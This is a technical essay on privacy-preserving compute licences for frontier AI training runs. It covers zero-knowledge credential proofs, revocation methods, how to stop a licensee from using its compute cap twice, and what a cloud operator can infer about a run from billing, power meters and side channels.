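The operator sees both ends of the range. If Larkfield chose its own upper bound of 6,000 to save a few hundred bytes, the operator would learn that Larkfield's cap lies between 1.1×10^26 and 6×10^26 FLOP. If Larkfield always used 6,000 and no other licensee did, operators could also recognise its presentations. Bormann warns that observers can link presentations through such parameters. A bound that all licensees share reveals nothing about any of them. The agency should set it well above any cap it expects to grant, because raising it for one new licence would show everyone that somebody had received a very large cap.

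The lower bound has to change with the job. If Larkfield asks two operators to quote for the same run, both will see 1,122, but they will also see the same number of chips and the same dates.

A range proof needs an upper bound because BBS calculates modulo the prime r, where −822 is the same number as r − 822, so "at least" means something only within a limited range. The upper bound also protects the operator from licences without a cap. To conceal which fields a licence uses, Bormann has the issuer fill the empty ones with a decoy. In a numeric field, the decoy is an enormous number derived from a hash. The agency might also issue licences for small research projects on the same form, with the cap field empty. Without an upper bound, the holder of one of these could prove that its "cap" was at least 1,122, or almost any other figure. With a bound of 100,000, that proof fails because the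 decoy is too large.

The operator has to work out both bounds for itself, because in Bormann's format the holder sends the bounds with the proof and the application decides whether they are good enough. Fernhill could attach a valid proof that its cap is between 300 and 100,000, and an operator whose software checked only that the proof was valid would run the job.

### Types, sites and dates

No proof is needed for the type of training if the agency draws up a standard list of types and gives every licence a yes/no field for each one. Larkfield shows the field for pre-training language models, which contains "yes", and hides the others. The operator doesn't learn that the licence also permits fine-tuning, as it would if a single field listed both.

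Sites could work in the same way, with a field for every approved data centre in the country. For 200 data centres, this would add about 6 kB to a BBS presentation, but the agency would have to replace every licence whenever a new data centre opened. It is easier to manage a licence with five places for sites and fillers in the empty ones. Larkfield then has to prove that one of the places contains the northern data centre, without showing which one.

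To do so, Larkfield commits to all five places. Let h be the number that represents the northern data centre. If the first place contains h, then

C₁ − h·Y₁ = s₁·Y₀,

and Larkfield knows the multiplier s₁. If a place contains anything else, Larkfield cannot know a multiplier for it without solving the discrete logarithm problem. It therefore has to prove that it knows the multiplier for at least one of the five places.

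Larkfield can do this with five Schnorr proofs, one genuine and four fake. Faking a Schnorr proof is easy for anyone who knows the challenge in advance. In the toy example with M = 5·H, a cheat who expects the challenge 12 can pick 30 as the answer, send T = 30·H − 12·M, and pass without knowing the 5. In the either-or proof, each place has its own challenge, and the five challenges must add up to an overall challenge computed from a hash of all five T's. Larkfield can choose four challenges beforehand and fake those proofs. The sum then fixes the fifth challenge, which Larkfield can answer only if it knows the multiplier for that place. The fakes look exactly like the genuine proof, so the operator cannot tell which place holds its site.

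This takes two numbers for each place, or 320 bytes for five, besides the commitments. A filler cannot be mistaken for a real site, because Bormann chose a decoy text that no genuine value can match. For lists of hundreds of sites, Jens Groth and Markulf Kohlweiss designed a membership proof whose size grows much more slowly than the list.

Dates need range proofs like the one for the cap. Bormann stores dates in hidden fields, as seconds since the start of 1970. In his example, the holder proves that a credential has not yet expired, using the current time as the lower bound for its expiry date. For an 80-day job starting on 1 March, the operator must instead use the end of 19 May. A second range proof shows that the licence had begun by 1 March.

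Neither proof would be needed if the shared header named the licence year, but a run from November to February would then need two licences, and the operator would have to split the run's compute between them.

### Tying the proof to one job

Someone could still take a valid proof and use it for another job, unless it is tied to this one. The presentation header does this. Bormann requires two entries in it, the operator's identifier as the *audience* and the operator's random number as the *nonce*, and he allows others without defining any. A licensing scheme would add the hash of the job request:

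```
alg:    BBS-MOD
aud:    (identifier of the northern operator)
nonce:  f4Oa3wT0…
job:    (hash of the job request)
```

The first line names the signature method. The proof's challenge depends on the whole header, so changing a single character of it would make Larkfield's answers wrong.

The operator checks that it is the named audience and that it issued this nonce for this transaction. It then hashes the job request it is about to schedule and compares the result with the last line. The request should include Larkfield's customer account as well as the chips, dates, type and site, so that another customer cannot submit the same request.

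The range proof and the either-or proof do not need a separate header because they refer to commitments that Larkfield created for this presentation, and the operator takes those commitments from the BBS proof. If Fernhill attached a range proof that Oakmere had made for its own larger cap, the proof would not match the commitment to Fernhill's cap.

### Keys in secure hardware

The operator also needs to know that the customer controls the licence's key. A secret number in a hidden field offers some protection, but software can copy it. A key inside a hardware security module never leaves the module. However, Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021) observed that such hardware can often only sign with ECDSA, which is hard to combine with BBS.

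Larkfield cannot send the operator an ECDSA signature, because it would have to reveal the public key as well. It cannot include the hardware key among the secrets in its BBS proof either. The challenge in that proof depends on the blinds for all the secrets, and, as Bernstein and colleagues explain, a hardware signer cannot reveal its blind. The two systems also use different elliptic curves, so their arithmetic uses different primes and a single answer cannot work for both, although one works for the cap. A coordinate of an ECDSA key can also be slightly too large for a BBS field, so Bormann splits each of the two coordinates in half and stores the halves in four fields.

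Larkfield therefore has to prove that it has a valid ECDSA signature on the presentation header, made with the key in those four fields, without revealing the signature or the key. Faz-Hernández and his co-authors published a way to check an ECDSA signature against a committed public key. The current version of Bormann's draft defines the statement to prove but has only a placeholder for the method. *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding* (Lehmann, Levin and Zacharakis, 2026), also a draft, specifies a candidate method that needs no circuit.

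Identity wallets have had this difficulty for years. In *Innovation Highlights of EUDI Funke*, a talk on a German programme to develop prototype wallets, Lehmann says that researchers worked out how to tie zero-knowledge credentials to hardware keys in 2010. A standard interface for security chips followed in 2013, but manufacturers did not build it into phone chips. She says this is why such credentials were not considered for Europe's planned wallet. A company called Ubique has since connected them to existing chips, using a method that takes about 800 milliseconds and 150 kB.

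Bernstein and his co-authors propose hardware that avoids the mismatch between curves by making Schnorr signatures on BBS's curve. Their design requires Larkfield's software to shift those signatures. An existing internet specification for Schnorr proofs would not allow this, so the hardware would need a different format. It would also need to accept the unusual starting point on the curve that BBS uses for keys.

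Ubique's 800 milliseconds is a trivial delay for a developer, so the existing hardware is good enough. Longfellow avoids the problem because its circuit already checks ECDSA signatures.

### Replay, relay and a copied licence

The simplest attack is *replay*. Suppose a dishonest employee of the northern operator keeps Larkfield's presentation and sends it to a second operator. The second operator rejects it because it names the wrong audience and contains a nonce the second operator never issued. If the employee instead attaches the presentation to another customer's job at the northern site, the check fails because the nonce belongs to an earlier transaction and the job hash is wrong. This protection depends on the operator choosing unpredictable nonces and keeping track of them, and Bormann requires verifiers to do both.

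In a *relay* attack, the attacker forwards a new presentation. Suppose Fernhill also rents out spare chips and Larkfield wants some of them. Fernhill asks the northern operator to run a large job, receives a nonce, and passes it to Larkfield as its own. Larkfield makes a presentation for its small job at Fernhill, and Fernhill forwards it to the northern operator. The nonce is correct, but the presentation has Fernhill as its audience and contains the hash of a different job, so the northern operator refuses it.

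The audience check fails if Larkfield's software copies the operator's name from the incoming message, since Fernhill could write the northern operator's name there. Larkfield should take the name from its rental contract. It should also write the job request itself, or at least compare the request with the contract before signing the request's hash.

None of this helps if Larkfield is a willing partner. Larkfield could use its hardware key to make a presentation for Fernhill's job, with Fernhill's account in the request. The proof would be valid, because a licence that permits such a job exists. The best defence here is to reveal the holder's name, so that the operator can compare it with the name on the account and notice that Fernhill is using somebody else's licence. Operators usually know their customers' names, so Larkfield would give up little privacy, although two operators could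 then link its presentations. If the law let developers stay anonymous, the agency would have to rely on penalties for lending licences.

A thief might instead copy the licence from Larkfield's servers. The secret number in the hidden field stops the thief only if Larkfield stores the number somewhere else. If Larkfield keeps its signing key in a hardware module, the thief can't sign the presentation header and so can't complete the proof. An intruder who controlled Larkfield's servers could still send the module something to sign. Since Larkfield needs few presentations, it could set the module to require approval from two employees for each one.

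A presentation that passes all these checks proves that the agency signed a licence that has a cap of at least 1.122×10^26 FLOP and permits pre-training language models at the northern data centre throughout the 80 days. It also proves that someone who controls the licence's key approved this request for this operator. The licence therefore covers the declared job, although Larkfield might run a different job or show the same cap to several operators.

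## Revocation and double use of a hidden licence

Larkfield's presentation leaves out the licence number. With the number, an operator can check whether the agency has withdrawn the licence, and several operators can add up the jobs run under one licence. If operators don't have the number, a developer could keep using a withdrawn licence or use the same cap several times. Cryptographers have remedies for both problems, but someone has to publish or keep a list that every operator trusts.

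### How a status list reveals a licence's position

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies a status lookup for ordinary credentials such as SD-JWTs and mdocs. The agency assigns each licence a position in a long list of bits, and writes that position and the list's web address into the licence. The bit is 0 while the licence is valid and 1 once the agency has withdrawn it. With two bits per licence, the agency could also mark a licence as suspended. The agency signs and publishes the whole list. The operator reads the position from the licence, downloads the list, checks the signature and looks at the bit.

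Because the operator downloads the whole list, the agency's server does not learn which licence the operator is checking. Looker and colleagues contrast this with an older protocol for website certificates, in which the browser queries a third party about one site and so reveals which site its user is visiting. The download itself could still suggest that a large job is about to start. Operators can avoid this by fetching the list every hour, whether or not they have a new customer. An AI licensing list would be tiny, since forty licences fit in five bytes.

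Each licence has its own position, so the position identifies Larkfield's presentations as well as the licence number would. It also lets an operator keep checking the licence's status after the job. An operator that learned Larkfield's position in March could check the same bit in November and see that the agency had suspended the licence, which would be useful to a competitor.

Single-use copies of the licence help if each copy has its own position in the status list. A reviewer quoted in the review record of the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) asked whether copies may share a position. They should not, because operators could then match them. With thirty copies for each of forty licensees, the list is still only 150 bytes. But if the agency withdraws Larkfield's licence, it has to change all thirty bits at once. Anyone who compares the old and new lists can see which thirty positions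 changed together, and two operators that each hold one of them can conclude that they had the same customer.

### Licences that expire every week

BBS and zero-knowledge proofs can hide the position too, but then the operator has nothing to look up. The simplest solution is a licence that expires quickly. The agency puts the current week in the header that all licensees share, keeps the real end date in a hidden field, and signs a new copy every Monday for each licensee in good standing. It withdraws a licence by not signing the next copy.

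Looker and colleagues object that regular reissue burdens the issuer's infrastructure. That matters when an issuer handles millions of identity cards, but forty licensees need only 2,080 signatures a year. The agency could send each copy a few days early so that a short outage wouldn't interrupt anyone's training.

A withdrawal takes effect within a week, provided that the operator asks for a new proof every week. Larkfield's 80-day job starts on Monday, 1 March 2027, so it would need twelve presentations. If the operator checked only the first, a withdrawal on 8 March would not affect the run, which ends on 19 May. Every method here needs repeated checks, because a proof can show only that the licence was valid when the holder made the proof.

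The operator also has to know that each new presentation comes from the licensee that started the run. Otherwise, if Larkfield lost its licence, Oakmere could present its own on Larkfield's behalf. Larkfield can show that it is the same licensee by including in each presentation a pseudonym that does not change at this operator.

Operators learn only that the licence is current. The agency learns who asks for renewals, which reveals nothing about training if every licensee renews automatically. A developer that distrusts the agency may still dislike this method, because the agency can end a licence by not replying, and nobody else would see this happen.

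### Accumulators

In 2002, a year after publishing their credential system, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya showed how to revoke such credentials with an accumulator that represents all the valid ones. Their accumulator uses arithmetic modulo the product of two secret primes. In 2005, Lan Nguyen published one based on pairings, which fits BBS more naturally.

The agency picks a secret number x, separate from its signing key, and publishes x·P₂. It gives each licence a number e in a hidden field and publishes a point V. Each licensee also receives a *witness*, the point

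W = 1/(x + e) · V.

Anyone with W and e could check that pair(W, x·P₂ + e·P₂) = pair(V, P₂). This is the BBS signature equation with W in place of A and V in place of B. Larkfield can therefore disguise W in a similar way, prove that the equation holds, and use a single answer to show that the hidden e is the one in its licence.

Suppose the agency withdraws Oakmere's licence, whose number is f. It publishes f and a new point, V′ = 1/(x + f) · V. Larkfield then updates its own witness without the agency's help:

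W′ = 1/(f − e) · (W − V′).

An example with small numbers shows why Oakmere cannot do the same. Let x be 2, and let the licence numbers be 5 for Larkfield, 3 for Fernhill and 8 for Oakmere. If V is 350·P, then Larkfield's witness is 350/7·P = 50·P and Oakmere's is 350/10·P = 35·P. After Oakmere's licence is withdrawn, V′ is also 35·P. Larkfield calculates its new witness as (50 − 35)/(8 − 5)·P = 5·P, which is correct because 7 × 5 = 35. Oakmere would have to divide 35 − 35 by 8 − 8, which is undefined. To find a new witness some other way, it would need x. In the real scheme, nobody can work out these multiples from the points.

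The agency does one calculation for each withdrawal, but every remaining licensee then has to update its witness. Looker and colleagues say that accumulators and zero-knowledge methods face scalability issues in 2026 and have no standard yet. Scaling is a problem for an identity wallet, because people lose phones every day and hundreds of millions of others would have to process each loss. An AI licensing scheme with forty developers and perhaps two withdrawals a year would have no such difficulty, but the lack of a standard would affect it equally. Bernstein and colleagues name revocation among the extra modules that Europe's wallet needs for BBS, and it is the only one for which they link no draft.

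New licensees can join without any change to V, because the agency can calculate their witnesses from its current value. During an 80-day run, the operator therefore needs a new proof only when the agency withdraws somebody's licence. The agency should still sign V with a new date every day, so that nobody can pass off an old value as current.

An accumulator reveals only that the holder's licence is in the set, and anyone can see how often V changes. A dishonest agency could abuse it by giving one operator a special V for which only Larkfield has a witness. If the proof succeeded, the agency would know that the customer was Larkfield. Larkfield can guard against this by comparing the operator's V with the one on the agency's public site.

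### A proof about the status list

Larkfield can also leave the status list as it is and prove that the bit at its hidden position is 0. The operator downloads the list and checks the agency's signature itself, so the proof does not need to cover any hashing of the list. Larkfield secretly supplies one number, a *selector*, for each position, and the circuit checks that

1. every selector is 0 or 1;
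2. the selectors add up to 1, so that exactly one position is selected;
3. each position multiplied by its selector, added together, gives the position in Larkfield's licence;
4. each bit multiplied by its selector, added together, gives 0.

For a list of 1,024 positions, this takes about a thousand multiplications between hidden numbers, which is about a tenth of the number of equations Vega uses for one ECDSA signature. A list of a million positions would take a million multiplications, so a national identity scheme needs a more efficient method.

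With BBS, the agency can sign the gaps between withdrawn positions instead. If it has withdrawn positions 203 and 940, it signs three gaps every day: before 203, between 203 and 940, and after 940. Larkfield, at position 417, proves that it has today's signature on a gap that starts before its position and ends after it. This takes two range proofs like the one for the cap. Larkfield downloads all three gaps, so the agency does not learn which one it uses.

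| Method | What operators learn | What the agency learns | Delay before a withdrawal takes effect | Agency's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open status list | A position that identifies the licence | Nothing, unless operators forward the position | Until the next download | One signature per update |
| Open list with single-use copies | A new position each time, but a withdrawal links them | Can trace any copy that an operator forwards | Until the next download | About thirty copies per licensee |
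| Weekly licences | That the licence is current | Who renews | Up to a week | One signature per licensee each week |
| Accumulator | That the licence is current | Nothing | Until the next download | One calculation per withdrawal and a daily signature |
| Proof about a list | That the licence is current | Nothing | Until the next download | One signature per update, or one per gap |

The delays assume that the operator asks for a fresh proof during the job. Weekly licences seem the best starting point, because they need only BBS and Larkfield's job could use at most 10^25 FLOP in the week before a withdrawal took effect. An agency that must be able to stop a dangerous run within hours would need the accumulator or a proof about a list.

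### One cap shown to three operators

A current licence can still be used for more work than its cap allows. Larkfield's cap is 5,000 units of 10^23 FLOP. For simplicity, suppose the northern job counts as 1,120 units and Larkfield also books jobs of 2,500 and 2,000 units with two other operators.

| Operator | Job | What Larkfield proves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 1,120 | Cap is at least 1,120 | Pass |
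| Second | 2,500 | Cap is at least 2,500 | Pass |
| Third | 2,000 | Cap is at least 2,000 | Pass |
| Total | 5,620 | | 620 over the cap |

All three proofs are true, yet the excess is 6.2×10^25 FLOP, twice Fernhill's cap, and Larkfield could continue. Ten operators could each accept a job of 5,000 units. If the licence number were visible, the operators could at least compare records, and with a yes/no query the agency would keep the total itself. Unlinkability prevents the operators from matching records and makes the query pointless, so the total has to be obtained another way.

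### Why a pseudonym is not enough

Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, add a pseudonym to BBS presentations. Larkfield has a secret number n, and the agency's signature covers n although the agency never sees it. Each operator has a public name, which software turns into a point on the curve. Larkfield's pseudonym at that operator is

pseudonym = n · (point for the operator's name),

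and Larkfield proves that it used the n in its licence. The northern operator sees the same pseudonym every time. The second operator sees a different one, and the two cannot tell that they belong to one licensee, even if they compare records.

Larkfield and the agency choose n together. Larkfield sends the agency a commitment to one part, and the agency adds a random part of its own before signing. Two licensees therefore cannot arrange to share a pseudonym, and the agency cannot calculate any licensee's pseudonym.

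The pseudonym lets an operator add up a licence holder's jobs at its own site. If Larkfield has already booked 4,000 units there and asks for 2,000 more, the operator can demand a proof that the cap is at least 6,000, which Larkfield cannot provide. In the example above, each operator sees one pseudonym with one job, so no operator sees the total of 5,620.

If all operators used one shared name, such as "AI training 2027", Larkfield would have the same pseudonym everywhere. The operators could then add up its jobs, but they could also track it from site to site, just as they could with the licence number.

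Kalos and Bernstein illustrate a compromise with an invented example about hazardous chemicals. A buyer uses a different pseudonym with each vendor, so the vendors cannot work out its formulas or fix prices together. Each vendor reports its sales to a monitor, and the buyer gives only the monitor its secret number. The monitor uses this number to recalculate the pseudonyms and check that nobody is hoarding. In a licensing scheme, operators could report each job to a monitor in the same way. The monitor would learn the size, date and place of all Larkfield's jobs, while each operator would learn nothing about the jobs run by the others. Operators would have to report before starting a job and wait for a reply, or the monitor would find out too late that a licence had been overused.

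The agency could also divide the cap when it issues the licence, for example 1,500 units for the northern site, 2,500 for the second and 1,000 for the third. Each operator would use the pseudonym to total the jobs at its own site and refuse any job that took the total above the site's share. The third operator would refuse the job of 2,000 units, and the jobs accepted at the three sites could never total more than 5,000. The operators would not need a shared list, but Larkfield would have to return to the agency whenever it wanted to move work between sites. The agency would also have to keep n the same in every weekly copy of the licence, or the totals would restart each Monday.

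Pseudonyms weaken one of BBS's privacy guarantees, because a quantum computer could calculate n from a pseudonym of this simple form and use it to link all of Larkfield's old presentations. It could not do this from the BBS proofs alone.

### One-time serial numbers

Chaum faced the same problem in the 1980s with electronic money, which people could copy and spend twice. He gave every coin a serial number that the bank signs without seeing it. The shop sends the number to the bank, which refuses any number it has already received.

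The agency could divide Larkfield's cap into fifty slices of 100 units. Larkfield picks a random serial number for each slice, and the agency signs all fifty blindly. Then, for each job,

1. Larkfield rounds the job up to whole slices, so the northern job of 1,120 units takes twelve;
2. it sends the operator twelve signed serial numbers, and proves that they belong to the holder of the hidden licence;
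3. the operator checks the signatures and sends the numbers to a shared list;
4. the list's keeper rejects them if any number is already there, and otherwise adds all twelve;
5. the operator starts the job.

The second job takes 25 slices, which leaves 13. The third needs 20, so Larkfield would have to reuse at least seven numbers, and the keeper would recognise them. The numbers do not show who holds the licence because the agency never saw them, but without the proof in step 2, Larkfield could buy spare slices from Oakmere. Larkfield loses 80 units to rounding on the northern job. Slices of one unit would avoid this loss but would require sending 1,120 numbers.

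Yun and colleagues avoid storing the serial numbers by calculating them from one secret. Their anonymous rate-limited credentials, or ARC, produce a *tag* for each use:

tag = 1/(m + i) · T.

Here m is Larkfield's secret, i counts the uses from 0, and T is a public point that everyone derives from an agreed text. Larkfield hides i in a commitment and proves that i is below the limit. With a limit of fifty, Larkfield can produce exactly fifty different tags, from i = 0 to i = 49. For a fifty-first use, it must repeat an i, which gives a tag already on the list. Each use takes a little over a kilobyte.

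ARC would need three changes for AI licences. First, the text used to compute the tag T must be the same for all operators, because if it included the operator's name, Larkfield would get fifty fresh tags at each one. Second, ARC's limit is public, so a limit that reflected the licence would reveal Larkfield's cap. Larkfield should instead prove that i is below a hidden number in its licence. Third, only the server that issued an ARC credential can check it, because the check requires the server's secret key. Either operators would have to send each presentation to the agency, or the agency would have to use a signature that anyone can check.

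A developer also has to keep track of its uses of the licence. If Larkfield restored its software from an old backup, it might reuse a value of i. The list's keeper would reject the job, and the matching tags would show that both jobs used the same licence.

These schemes need the list to be online when a job starts. In 1988 Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor described electronic cash that works offline and exposes anyone who spends a coin twice. A licence could work the same way. Suppose the number 37 stands for Larkfield's name, and the serial number comes with a second hidden number, 5. The operator sends a random challenge, and Larkfield answers with 37 + 5 × challenge, modulo 101, and proves that it calculated the answer correctly. For a challenge of 12, the answer is 97. As in a Schnorr proof, one answer reveals nothing about Larkfield's name.

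If Larkfield uses the same serial number again, another operator sends a different challenge, say 20, and gets the answer 36. Anyone who has both answers can calculate (36 − 97)/(20 − 12) = 5 modulo 101, and then 97 − 12 × 5 = 37. Operators could therefore start jobs during an outage and send in their records later. An operator that discovers a fraud on the second day of an 80-day run can still prevent most of the run, whereas a shop has usually handed over the goods by the time it discovers one.

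### A hidden balance

Serial numbers divide the cap into fixed slices. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) keeps the cap as one hidden balance, from which the holder can spend any amount. The tokens were designed for web services that sell credits, where the service that issues the tokens also checks them. For a licence, the agency would issue and check the tokens, and the operator would pass messages between the agency and Larkfield.

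At the start, Larkfield picks a random serial number, which Schlesinger and Katz call a *nullifier*, and sends the agency a commitment to it. The agency signs the commitment together with the balance of 5,000, using a variant of BBS. To book the northern job,

1. Larkfield reveals the nullifier and the amount, 1,120, but not the balance;
2. it picks a new nullifier and commits to it together with the remaining balance, 3,880;
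3. it proves that the agency signed the old balance with this nullifier, that 1,120 plus the new balance equals the old one, and that the new balance is not negative;
4. the agency checks the proof, makes sure that the old nullifier is not on its list, and adds it;
5. the agency signs the new commitment without seeing what it contains.

The blind signing in the last step works as it does for the holder's secret in BBS. The next time, Larkfield spends from 3,880.

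| Job | Balance before | Amount | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 5,000 | 1,120 | 3,880 |
| Second | 3,880 | 2,500 | 1,380 |
| Third | 1,380 | 2,000 | Would be −620, so no valid proof exists |

Larkfield could try to deduct the third job from the old balance of 3,880. It could prove that 3,880 − 2,000 is not negative, but it would have to reveal the nullifier it used for the second job.

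If every licence uses 17 bits for the balance, enough for caps up to 1.3×10^28 FLOP, each proof is about 2.6 kB. The list grows by 32 bytes for each job. All licensees have to use the same number of bits, just as they have to use the same upper bound in the range proof.

Schlesinger and Katz also let the issuer return unused credits, which would suit training runs. An operator might count a job as 1,120 units by assuming peak speed when the job uses only 450, and the agency could then return 670. In their protocol, though, the issuer returns credits in step 5, when it signs the new balance. If the agency waited until the job ended to sign, Larkfield could not use the rest of its licence for 80 days. The agency should sign the remaining 3,880 units at once and issue the 670 as a separate token later.

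The same waiting step is an advantage for web services, because a customer can use its balance for only one request at a time. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger gives this as one reason for preferring credit tokens to ARC. He also cites revocation, since the issuer can refuse to sign the new balance of a customer that misbehaves.

This would not replace the status list or the accumulator. If the operator catches the customer breaking the rules during the job, the agency can withhold the new balance without knowing who the customer is. But suppose the agency discovers in May that Larkfield lied in its model plan. The agency would know that Larkfield must lose its licence but could not recognise Larkfield's next request among the others. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft about automated visitors to websites, excludes lists of banned visitors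 for this reason.

A licensing scheme would also have to prevent transfers. Schlesinger and Katz allow a holder to spend zero credits, which replaces the token with a new one of the same value. They suggest this as a safe way to give a token to someone else, but Oakmere could use it to sell 2,000 units of its cap to an unlicensed company. To prevent this, the token would need to contain the holder's secret from the licence, and the proof would need to show that the secret in the token matches the one in the licence. The proof should also cover the hash of the job request, as a licence presentation does.

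If the agency recorded the old nullifier and the connection failed before Larkfield received the new signature, Larkfield would lose the remaining 3,880 units. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require the holder to save its secrets before it spends anything, and the issuer to keep its reply available for the holder to collect. A quantum computer would affect the scheme in the same way as it would affect BBS.

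### Who keeps the shared list

Whoever keeps the list of used numbers learns something from every job. For a hidden balance, the agency is the obvious choice, since only it can sign the new balance. The agency sees the amount, the time and the operator that sent the request, but not the licensee. It may still be able to guess the licensee, because it has read every developer's model plan. If only Larkfield's plan describes a run of about 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2027, a request for 1,120 units on 1 March is almost certainly Larkfield's.

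With one-time serial numbers, a party other than the agency can keep the list of used numbers. The operator can check the agency's signatures itself and ask the keeper only whether the numbers are new. The keeper then sees how many slices each operator's customers use, while the agency sees nothing unless the keeper shares its records. Operators should not run the list jointly, because each would learn how much licensed training its competitors had sold. In an older design for rate-limited web tokens, described in slides from an IETF meeting, a separate mediator similarly enforces the limit and learns something about each user. The user's privacy depends on the mediator, the issuer and the website not sharing what they know.

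In an international scheme, all operators must check the same list. If two countries kept separate copies and synchronised them once an hour, Larkfield could use the same serial numbers in both countries between updates. Schlesinger and Katz require the issuer to check a nullifier and record it in a single step, because otherwise two requests sent at the same moment could both pass. Countries that will not accept a common list could give each licence a separate allowance for each country.

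A hidden balance makes sense for a developer that wants to hide its activity from the agency as well as from operators, perhaps because the agency belongs to a foreign government, and only if there are enough similar licensees that the agency cannot guess which one is involved. Larkfield mostly wants to hide its plans from operators, and pseudonyms with reports to a monitor do that with less new cryptography. They also give the agency the totals it would probably want anyway. However, this scheme works much like the yes/no query and also needs a server that answers before each job.

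All of these methods depend on the operator checking the list. An operator eager for business could skip the check and let Larkfield train without using up any of its cap. An operator could also submit Larkfield's serial numbers and then refuse the job, and Larkfield would lose that part of its cap. The keeper should therefore sign a receipt containing the hash of the job request for every entry, and send it to both sides. An operator without a receipt for a job could not claim to have checked the list, and Larkfield could use its copy to reclaim units for a job that never ran.

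## What the operator can see for itself

A valid presentation shows the operator that some licence covers the declared job. The operator also owns the chips, power meters and network, and has a contract with the customer. It can use these to check part of the declaration and to work out part of what the proof hides.

### What bills and meters reveal

Cloud providers already keep detailed records so that they can charge customers and manage their machines. Ansari lists the hardware configuration, the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the layout of the network between chips, power draw and network traffic. For Larkfield's licence, the result would look like this:

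| Field | What the operator learns anyway | What a hidden licence still protects |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The customer's name, from the contract and payments | Very little |
| Licensing body | Its name, which every presentation shows | Nothing |
| Cap | That it is at least 1,122 units of 10^23 FLOP | How far above 1,122 it is |
| Permitted type of training | That the chips are training something | Any other types the licence allows |
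| Model plan | The run's compute, the model's rough size, the end of training | Data sources, design details, release plans, later models |
| Permitted sites | This site | The other two sites |
| Validity dates | The 80 days of the job, and the licence year if the header shows it | The exact dates, if the agency hides them |
| Licence number and public key | Nothing | Links to jobs at other operators |

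The operator can estimate the run's compute much more closely than the licence check requires. The bill will show 16,384 chips × 80 days × 24 hours, or about 31.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $63 million at the assumed $2 an hour. At peak speed, that is 1.12×10^26 FLOP. In a large run the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and 35 to 40 per cent of peak is a realistic average. The run would therefore use

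0.35 to 0.40 × 1.12×10^26 ≈ 3.9×10^25 to 4.5×10^25 FLOP.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, using about 3.8×10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. At 38 per cent of peak, that would take 71 days. An operator that knew this would guess from the figure above that Larkfield was training a model of about the same size.

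Power meters can improve the estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Larkfield's chips alone could draw 11.5 megawatts, and a drop in power draw would show when the run had stopped. Converting watts to FLOP is still rough, because chips also use power to move data. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best achievable speed and the power it should draw among the unsolved research problems.

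The operator can estimate the model's size from its saved copies. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case of a crash, and if Larkfield keeps them on the operator's disks, encryption will hide their contents but not their length. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 GB, or two bytes per parameter. A full copy also includes the optimiser's data (running averages that guide each update), which makes it several times larger, but an operator that knows the usual formats can allow for this. Larkfield could hide the model's size by padding the files with random data or storing them elsewhere.

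The operator could go further and read the data passing between its servers, which contains the model's internal calculations, but the rental contract would normally forbid this. Larkfield can also encrypt its data and use the chips' Confidential Computing mode, which is designed to protect data while a chip works on it.

The operator's estimate of the run's compute, made from its own records, may hurt Larkfield more than disclosing the cap would have. A competitor could estimate the efficiency of Larkfield's algorithms only roughly from the cap. The operator will know the compute to within perhaps ten or twenty per cent, so it can estimate the efficiency more closely once Larkfield releases the model and its benchmark scores are public.

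A hidden licence therefore mainly protects information about what Larkfield does elsewhere or later. The operator cannot tell whether this job takes up nearly all of Larkfield's budget or a hundredth of it. It does not learn about jobs at other operators, the other two sites, or the models the plan describes for the autumn. These are probably the most important secrets for a developer whose operator also sells AI models.

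### The few developers it could be

An unlinkable proof hides Larkfield among the licensees that could have made the same proof. This group may be very small. Heim and colleagues expect only a few organisations to have the resources to develop the most advanced models.

Suppose the agency has forty licensees. Nine have caps of at least 1,122 units, and four of those may train at the northern site. The operator can then narrow the licensee down to four, even though the proof reveals nothing beyond its statement. If one of the four trains only in its own data centres and another has announced a run abroad, two remain.

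If each operator sees a fixed pseudonym for each customer and adds up the customer's jobs, the group can shrink with every job. For a second job of 2,500 units, the customer would have to prove that the cap is at least 3,622, and perhaps only two of the four have a cap that large. Single-use copies would prevent the operator from linking the jobs through the licence, but it could still link them through the customer account.

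The operator would usually know who its customer is, because somebody has to sign a $63 million contract and pay the invoices, and Larkfield's engineers will call when machines fail. A broker could rent the chips on Larkfield's behalf, but then the broker would know Larkfield's name.

Where customer-identification rules apply, they would stop a provider from serving an anonymous customer, but not from accepting a licence proof that leaves out the holder's name. Larkfield would identify itself when it opened its account and could then present a licence with the holder's field hidden. The rules differ between countries and change over time. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the US Department of Commerce was working on a proposed rule to implement the customer checks in Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Sanctions laws have a similar effect, because a provider cannot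 check a customer against a sanctions list without knowing who it is.

Larkfield therefore gains almost nothing by hiding its name in the licence, unless the law lets the agency vouch for customers and a trusted broker handles the contract.

### Checking that the job is the declared one

Larkfield cannot easily understate the size of its job, because the operator allocates the chips and can switch them off on 19 May. The operator can check the site just as easily, but the type of training is much harder to check.

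An operator can usually tell training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using power draw, network traffic and chip activity. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used power alone. He put a current sensor on one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. His classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's parameters, made training especially easy to recognise.

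Gargiulo has in mind an inspector who distrusts the data centre's owner. Software can fake the chip's own power readings, so the inspector couldn't rely on them but could use an external sensor. Companies that train in their own data centres would need to be checked this way.

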